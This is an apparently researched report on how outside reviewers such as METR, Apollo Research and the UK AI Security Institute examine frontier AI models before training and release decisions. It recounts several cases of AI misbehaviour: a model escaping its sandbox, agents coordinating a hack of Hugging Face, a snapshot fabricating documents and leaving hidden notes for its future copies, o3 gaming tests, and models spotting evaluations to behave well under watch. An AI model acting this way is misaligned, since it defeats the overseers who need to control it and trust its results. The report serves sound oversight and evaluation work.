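# Outside review of AI deployment decisions when the developer hires the reviewer

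## How outside reviews enter decisions to train and release AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called developers in this report, decide for themselves when to train a model, when to put it to use and when to release it to the public. Since 2023, several developers have asked other organisations to examine a model, or the developer's own case that the model is safe, at some point in this process. An outside reviewer is an organisation separate from the developer that tests the model or checks the safety claims, whether or not it is paid.

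Outside review of an AI model resembles an audit of company accounts in that the company under review chooses the reviewer. The comparison is useful but overstates how formal AI review has been. Financial auditors follow published standards, and the law often requires their audits, while outside reviewers of AI models have mostly relied on agreements with the developer and methods they devised themselves.

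### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. During training, the developer saves copies of the model (checkpoints) and can test each one.

Starting or continuing a training run is a scaling decision, and outsiders have had little part in such decisions. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI made that decision itself, and no outside reviewer could have stopped the company if it had chosen to continue.

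Developers then usually make two deployment decisions, one for internal use and one for public release, because their staff often start using a model well before the public can. Internal use carries its own risks, since the model may be writing the company's code and running its experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in a January 2025 entry in its work list, *Updates*, that this makes tests before public release an inadequate way to manage risk. METR later tried another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating developers gave it their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI at work. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, regardless of the developers' release plans.

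Outside reviewers have most often had input on decisions to release a model publicly. OpenAI described one round of outside review, for its 2025 model o3, in answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI gave reviewers early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The American and British government institutes tested for cyber and biological capabilities, among others. METR measured how well the model could act on its own, Apollo Research looked for scheming and deception, and Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills. OpenAI reported findings in the system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model, and kept the final say over its contents.

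The reviewer's findings go to people inside the company who have many other things to weigh. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the equivalent policy.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and risk reports

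Both of those policies are safety frameworks, published documents that link levels of capability or risk to the safeguards a developer will require. A level that triggers some action is called a threshold. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each dangerous ability it tracks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists these abilities as biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches High in any of them, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release.

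Outside review has a modest place in this scheme. OpenAI commits to engaging experts "across and beyond OpenAI". In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* relates OpenAI's practices to new laws in California and the European Union and includes a section on input from external experts. In a September 2026 statement on critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI promised that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" of its choosing would test its new Astra model.

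Anthropic has changed its approach more. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds, or if stronger safeguards were already in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, explains that the first edition committed Anthropic to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, substantially rewrote the policy and relies heavily on risk reports.

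A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets rules for the timing and contents of these reports. A separate part on external review covers the choice of reviewers, their access and what a review should contain. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, points out that in version 3.0 Anthropic committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review. In April Anthropic then authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

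Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar, with thresholds called "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 edition, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. It does the same before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company conducts these reviews itself and decides when to consult outsiders.

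None of these frameworks binds the developer as a contract with someone else would. Anthropic (2026) calls its own a "voluntary framework". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led its rewriting conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The company went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in under five months. At least one of those revisions strengthened outside review, but the developer can still rewrite the framework it is checked against, within whatever limits the new laws impose.

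### Four kinds of review

Outside review covers different kinds of work, the oldest of which is testing the model itself. The reviewer sets tasks, tries to get the model to show its full ability (elicitation), and records what it does. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has an entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, that lists strategic deception, sabotage and in-context scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) among the behaviours tested, with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints for comparison. People can also test by hand. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialists tested a version of the model that answers any request with their own biological scenarios, then scored how much its answers would help a novice.

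A reviewer can also criticise the developer's reasoning instead of testing the model. While preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method. It changed the procedure in response to some recommendations and explained why it turned down others.

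METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's pilot review in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's access varies a good deal between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also had extensive other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published this review on November 5, nearly four months after July 15, so the public finding came too late to inform decisions made over the summer.

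A narrower job for reviewers is to check whether the developer did what its framework requires. This is the closest outside review comes to an ordinary audit, but so far it is largely an ambition. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants outside evaluators to verify that companies keep to their safety practices and commitments. Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and that outsiders would do better to produce new evidence and publish it. That seems right for claims about overall risk but is less persuasive for procedural promises, because an outsider could check today whether a developer gave its reviewer the promised access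 or published a risk report on time.

In embedded evaluation, reviewers work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. They can use this access to test models, criticise arguments or check compliance, and to study questions that no single release raises. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for instance, uses extensive access to internal evidence to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

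### Who picks the reviewer, and what the reviewer may do

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. The company says that no payment depends on the result. A hired reviewer is one that the developer selects and pays in money. An invited reviewer is one that the developer selects and admits without paying it money, even if it gets free use of the models. A state reviewer, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is publicly funded and answers to a government, but it too has generally needed the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. For o3, OpenAI says it "granted early access" to the UK institute and its American counterpart.

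The four reviewers below cover most of the range. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR and the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than the others.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who sees the result | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The developer; Anthropic's trust must approve reviewers of risk reports | Donors; METR takes no fee from developers | The developer, then the public, minus redactions | No |
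| Apollo Research (at OpenAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI offers pay or free model use | OpenAI, then the public, minus redactions | No |
| Accenture (at Anthropic) | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic, as the client | Anthropic; the public sees less than from METR | No such power announced |
| UK AI Security Institute | The state sets it up; the developer admits it | Taxpayers | The developer and the government; the public sees what they publish | No |

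Outside "oversight" can mean the power to advise, certify or veto. Advice is a finding that the decision-maker can accept or ignore. Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a set standard, and it has force when a law or a customer requires the certificate. With a veto, the release cannot go ahead until the reviewer agrees. Outside reviewers of frontier models today have the power to advise.

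Some outside reviewers can advise in public, which gives their advice some force, since a developer that ignores a published warning may damage its reputation or get into trouble with legislators. Certification would need an agreed standard, and if Cotra is right about the state of the science, nobody can write one for loss of control yet. A veto would need a law, or a developer willing to give up its own decision. Amodei's proposal, which is ambitious by industry standards, has evaluators verify, report incidents and help assess alignment, but even it does not let them halt a training run.

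### From GPT-4 to the pledges of September 2026

OpenAI says it began giving outsiders early model checkpoints with GPT-4, in 2023. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, was one of the groups that tested that model. At the end of the year it became independent and took the name METR. Some observers thought its work was an audit, or that METR officially oversaw the leading developers and would raise the alarm if it saw something bad. In 2024 METR clarified that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. Its early work had taken place under confidentiality agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

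According to the *GPT-4o system card*, METR and Apollo assessed that model in 2024 after OpenAI had released its text version. At a summit in Seoul the same year, developers agreed that they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". An employee of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, called the wording "quite soft" in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

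Events in 2026 changed the developers' tone. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, an open repository for AI models. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei published his essay days later, on September 12, and unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have permanent access equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also made promises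 about outside evaluation under a White House accord.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give METR this access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. This puts an outside reviewer close to the scaling decision. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that part looked a lot like contract work.

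Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but he judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks that assessment needs. Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI for four months.

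## What a reviewer can conclude from the access it is given

How much access a reviewer needs depends on the conclusion it wants to reach. An afternoon with a chatbot may be enough to show that it can give dangerous advice, but not to determine whether the company should release it. Several other claims fall between these two in strength, and it is easy to mistake a weaker claim for a stronger one.

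### From a test result to a judgement about safety

The narrowest claim a reviewer can make is that a model behaved a certain way in a particular test. To support it, the reviewer needs the transcript, the exact model version and the test conditions. Such a narrow finding can still matter. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports, in its May 2025 entry for Claude Opus 4, more strategic deception than Apollo had found in any frontier model it had previously studied. However, Apollo had tested an early snapshot, so the result did not establish how the released model would behave.

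Showing that a model lacks an ability takes much more work than showing that it has one. A single success proves that the model can do something, whereas a failure may be due to poor instructions, missing tools or a tester who gave up too soon. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that its testers tried about as hard as a capable attacker would.

A reviewer can't show that a model never misbehaves by running a limited number of trials. Suppose a reviewer runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no misbehaviour. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses in similar situations.

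Apollo Research's published conclusions have become more guarded. In November 2025, Apollo judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was "likely not capable" of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. By July 2026, it reported only that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The later statement is about relative risk, so it could be true of a model with dangerous abilities.

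A reviewer can also conclude that the developer's safety argument holds, but only if it has the full argument, the data behind it and a chance to question the people who wrote it. Test results alone are not enough, because the argument usually also depends on factors such as who can use the model, how the company monitors it and how well the safeguards work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) considers whether Anthropic supplied adequate evidence for its main claims. Much of that evidence was internal, including a staff survey and Anthropic's own tests of research ability, so a reader of the public report could not have made the same assessment.

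An argument can fail even when its conclusion is true. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk in question was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to show this. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would overestimate the strength of Anthropic's argument.

To check whether a company follows its safety framework, a reviewer needs dated records of what the company did, because even a sound safety argument may describe a safeguard that the company has since switched off. Google DeepMind, for example, has promised to review its safety case before certain large internal deployments. An outsider could check this only by learning when staff started using the model and when the company finished the review. If the company chooses which records to hand over, the reviewer can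 confirm that those records show compliance but cannot rule out a breach elsewhere.

The strongest claim is that a deployment is acceptably safe. Compliance with a framework does not establish this, because the framework may be lax. The reviewer would need to know who will use the model, how well the safeguards will withstand determined attackers and how much damage a failure could do. Even then, the reviewer could only estimate the risk, and someone would still have to decide whether to accept it.

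That decision includes a value judgement. The developer and the reviewer might agree that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack but would also speed up medical research. Better testing might change that estimate, but it could not settle how many lives saved would justify the risk, or whether the people exposed to it should have a say. Experts in testing AI models have no special authority on these questions.

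The value judgement is easy to miss when a reviewer compares a new model with older ones. Apollo's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol supports a release only if the risk from the older models was acceptable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that outside tests of GPT-5.5 did not settle whether its safeguards were good enough, and that OpenAI made the decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them. This position is convenient for developers, but it is correct in one respect, because someone must still decide whether to accept the risk after the tests are done. That does not mean the developer should be the one to decide.

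### Why a clean result can mislead

Even a reviewer that owed nothing to the developer would face limits on testing, the most basic of which is time. Outside reviewers have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model before release, and sometimes no time at all. In April 2025, METR complained that it had had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that the model could score higher with more elicitation effort. METR had also caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour. METR repeated its view that testing before release is not enough by itself. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

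METR's scores for o3 were therefore a lower bound on what the model could do. A lower bound is useful for warning that a model may be dangerous, but much less useful for concluding that it is safe.

Better elicitation narrows the gap, and access affects how good the elicitation can be. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued in 2024 that if a reviewer gets somewhat deeper access than users will have and still fails to bring out a dangerous ability, the failure is stronger evidence that users will fail too. The evidence also goes out of date. UK AISI, the British government's institute, recommends repeating tests when a developer connects a model to new tools, lets it handle longer text or allows customers to retrain it, because each change can make the model more capable.

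Developers often put filters around a model to screen out dangerous requests, and these can make the model look less capable than it is. If a filter substitutes a vaguer answer without notifying the tester that it blocked the request, the tester may record that the model could not answer. This mistake matters because an attacker who gets around the filter or steals the model can use its full ability. A reviewer can avoid the mistake by testing the model both with and without its filters, but only if the developer supplies an unfiltered version. OpenAI has done so at least once, when it gave biology specialists a version that answers any request.

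Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave a rate of 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models that had gone through more reinforcement learning. Some searched the test environment for files with names like "grader.py" to learn how they would be scored. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also described experiments in which covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it. These experiments are better evidence than a simple correlation, since they indicate that the awareness causes some models to behave well.

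A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly change the results. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *p* when it thinks the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the reviewer will see misbehaviour at a rate of *p*(1 − *r*). With *r* at 90%, the observed rate is a tenth of the true one, and the 1,000 clean trials mentioned earlier provide about as much evidence as 100 unrecognised ones. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.3% to 3%. The reviewer does not know *r*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

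Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that tests can remain informative only if their designers allow for models that understand their situation and reason strategically. They propose using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to check the reasoning in safety cases that rely on tests. This would make the assumptions explicit, but a reviewer would still have to find out which of them hold for the model under review.

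Apollo faced both problems, short time and test recognition, when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo got access to an early checkpoint on January 24, 2026, and to another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment, and Ivanov reports that the model's awareness of the tests was one of the reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, lists Apollo and METR among the outside evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously for such awareness.

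Finally, the reviewer may not be testing the model that the public will use. Apollo Research describes the version of GPT-5.4 it tested as a "near-final checkpoint". The difference is probably small so close to release, but the reviewer usually has to take the developer's word for that. Testing the exact final version solves this problem, but that version may no longer show behavior that an earlier one did.

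### What deeper access adds

Anyone can test a model that is on the market. METR has done so with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks those assessments as having "no company involvement". A reviewer working this way has no obligation to the developer and can publish whatever it finds. But it can start only after the release, and with a closed model it sees only the finished product, usually without the model's full written reasoning. It can find that the model does something dangerous, but it has little basis for concluding that the model is incapable of it.

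Access to a model's internals lets researchers examine the computation that produces an answer. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that reviewers need this access to understand why a model behaves as it does. Apollo Research (2026) revisited the subject in May, considering models that recognise tests. A deceptive model that recognises a test can give harmless answers throughout, so a reviewer who sees only the answers cannot distinguish it from a harmless model. Its internals might reveal the deception, but researchers cannot yet read them reliably, so access improves the reviewer's chance of detecting deception without guaranteeing it.

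Training records could give a reviewer another way to catch a scheming model. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026), Apollo Research argues that such a model could get past tests of its final version only under two conditions. It would have to avoid visible misbehaviour while its developers were watching, and its reasoning would have to be so hard to understand that nobody could work out how it would act in other circumstances. Testers can in principle catch a model that fails to meet either condition. If both hold, the best hope is that the model gave itself away earlier in training, before it got good at concealment. Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to spot during training, but says it is very uncertain about this.

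The reviewer's simplest option is to test intermediate checkpoints. The developer can run the reviewer's tests itself and send back the transcripts, which exposes few secrets, or it can let the reviewer query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the reviewer can follow up on anything strange. However, a checkpoint may fake good behaviour in the reviewer's tests, and even direct access will not show whether the model also did so during training and was rewarded for it. To find out, the reviewer has to see the training tasks and the model's attempts at them.

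Apollo also wants records of the decisions staff made during training. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be reasonable. If they do it every time something alarming appears, they are in effect selecting for models whose reasoning does not alarm them, and the final version will look fine whether or not the problem has gone away. This history would be clear from a log of what staff saw and did, but not from the model and its training data.

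Developers have good reasons to be careful with such records. Apollo distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as details of an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much a reviewer can copy. But a reviewer can remember an algorithm, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it. Reviews of this kind carry that risk, but they can run alongside training and need not delay a release. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it intends to carry out these reviews itself, but readers can judge the argument without trusting Apollo.

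### The case for working inside the developer

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is inadequate. First, as METR had argued earlier, a misaligned model could do harm through internal use long before any release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to a warning. Third, a model may recognize that it is being tested.

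Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. According to Apollo, tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that reviewers need access equivalent to an employee's.

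The example shows that reviewers have to look earlier and more widely, but it does not show the second half of the argument, that they have to work inside the company. METR had already done a good deal from outside in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which grew out of a plan that METR (2025) had published to assess each company as a whole. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot between February 16 and March 16, 2026. They shared internal models with METR, along with the models' raw written reasoning, and disclosed non-public information on the pace of progress.

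METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR also wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week ahead, but they had no right to approve it. Until a company had approved any of its information for publication, it could drop out without METR telling anyone. METR discloses this arrangement, under which outsiders can see that four companies completed the exercise but cannot tell whether any others started it and dropped out.

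In that procedure, METR depended on what the companies chose to provide or thought to mention. A reviewer inside the company can come across something it did not know to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees matter because "They tell you what you’re missing." The chance of finding something unexpected seems to be the best argument for embedding, but it applies only if the reviewer can move around fairly freely.

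### What OpenAI's assessors may see

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI concerns subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert these measures;
- strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
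- if a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) holds that a developer must be able to make all four claims with confidence before it can safely continue developing frontier models. The claims cover far more than an ordinary pre-release test, and they are precise enough for a reviewer to prove wrong. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluation work this way in general, with reviewers trying to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims.

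The four claims need different evidence. The claim about tests is the most familiar, and a reviewer with good access to the model could largely assess it. Apollo could conclude that no model has attempted subversion in internal use only if it had a nearly complete record of that use and trusted the monitoring that produced the record. Assessing the claim about incentives requires training data. The claim about detection is partly a prediction, since it covers reasoning that models may not have produced yet.

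The terms for Apollo and METR that Mowshowitz quotes, and the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, show how much access OpenAI has given outside reviewers.

| Reviewer at OpenAI | Models it can use | Records it can use | Limit on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training, behaviour flagged by monitors | These are the terms for the first of two stages |
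| METR | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The model's attempts at tasks in training and testing, and monitoring records for that run | The first phase covers this one run |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with raw reasoning | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks, from early December |

These terms are generous by the standards of 2025. Apollo is getting much of what it asked for in July, including records of how OpenAI intervened in training. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

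What Apollo can conclude still depends heavily on what the words "selected" and "relevant" cover in the agreement. If a problem arose in a training run that OpenAI left out, Apollo could miss it even if it did an excellent job. A clean report from Apollo would therefore support the four claims for the models and records it examined, but would support them for OpenAI's models in general only to the extent that the selection was representative. Transluce can ask for more access during its review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know about those gaps. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

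Access to people is even narrower. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors appeared to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can talk freely to employees on a list OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

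The approved list weakens the best argument for embedding. If an employee who is not on the list is worried about a safety problem, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing it with them in any depth. The employees with the most to say may be the least willing to accept that. A limited pilot is still a reasonable way for a company to start, and some of the restrictions protect real secrets. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the phrase "scoped rules of access", which describes the arrangement more accurately than "employee-level".

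### What METR could use at Anthropic

Press accounts of METR's access at Anthropic seem to conflict because they describe two arrangements. One is METR's assessment, published on November 5, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The other is the employee-like access that Anthropic announced on October 15.

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the records covered test scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and surveys of employees. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. A compliance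 check would need this kind of information, which an outsider can't get from public launches alone.

Accounts differ most on METR's access to the unreleased models. Lorica writes that METR lacked "unrestricted access" to them, which might suggest that it had restricted use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. These statements can both be true, but Brinsa's is more informative. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models during the project and that METR used most of it for data analysis, which is different from testing the models.

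METR's conclusions about an unreleased model relied on scores that Anthropic had produced. METR could question the staff behind those scores and compare the scores with other records, which is far more than a reader of a system card can do. But it could not rerun the tests to check the scores. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

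EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the October arrangement gives six METR staff access to Anthropic's internal tools, company equipment and a place to work. The arrangement started about nine weeks into an eleven-week assessment, so the November findings may rest on only about two weeks of employee-like access.

Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Whether the gap closes is a good test of the new arrangement, and the next assessment should give a better idea of whether it is closing. Access alone will not be enough, because evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out.

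### Facts the reviewer has to take on trust

No matter how good its access is, a reviewer will reach some conclusions that depend on facts it cannot check. METR identifies the assumptions behind its conclusion, asks the developer for explicit assurances about them, and takes the answers into account when deciding how much it can claim.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, part of its evidence was the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming or has noticed that it is being tested. Written reasoning is good evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to keep such thoughts out of it. METR could read the reasoning but could not inspect the training, so it depended on OpenAI's assurances about how the company had trained the model. Later that year, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it asked Anthropic to complete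 a checklist on the assumptions that mattered most to the argument.

With a completed checklist, METR can conclude that the model is unlikely to be dangerous in the ways METR considered, if the developer's statements are true. This is weaker than an independent finding but much better than leaving the assumptions unstated, because the developer has to give specific answers. If an answer is false, an employee who knows better has a specific statement to contradict, and the company cannot claim it was never asked.

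The checklist is less useful against honest mistakes. Training a frontier model involves many teams, and the person who fills in the checklist may not know that one of them included the wrong data. Records of the training run could reveal such an error, and OpenAI is due to give Apollo some of these records. A reviewer with that access could check the developer's answers against what happened in training, at least for the runs it is allowed to see.

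## What outside reviews have changed in practice

In spring 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy a model that Apollo had tested. This is probably the bluntest advice an outside reviewer has publicly given a developer, so it is a good first case for judging whether reviews change decisions.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, as a check on blind spots in its own assessment. In Apollo's tests, the snapshot sometimes fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write self-propagating worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised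 against deploying it internally or publicly.

Anthropic printed Apollo's advice in its system card on May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days later. Anthropic replied that it had already seen much the same behaviour, and attributed most of it to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the whole explanation, and it made several changes to the model's training before release.

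Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Its own tests of similar scenarios led it to believe that the final model behaved about as well as models already on the market.

Anthropic followed the advice in a narrow sense, since Apollo had objected to the snapshot and Anthropic released a later version. It is much less clear that the advice changed anything, because Anthropic already knew about the fault and would presumably have fixed it anyway. The fault was serious enough that the snapshot would try to help a user buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic's reply also did not address internal use, which Apollo had advised against too. The obvious way to check the fixes was to have Apollo repeat its tests. Without that, readers had only Anthropic's assessment of the released model, since Apollo had assessed a snapshot they could not use.

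Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 the following February did not stop Anthropic from releasing that model either.

### METR's two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's first two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In both cases, the models were already on the market when METR started work, and METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

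METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found the risk low. METR received a draft of Anthropic's report on August 20 and the last version on October 26, and both sides revised their documents several times in between. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The two lists are not directly comparable because METR added some new issues between versions, but Anthropic had clearly fixed many of the earlier ones.

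Anthropic first answered, on METR's checklist of assumptions, that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can make the reasoning unreliable as evidence, so METR also recommended that Anthropic avoid it where possible. Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. If Anthropic followed through, the review changed how it trains models, which would be a bigger effect than the revisions to the report.

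The second review went faster. METR began its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on February 11, six days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report within a week, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections in response.

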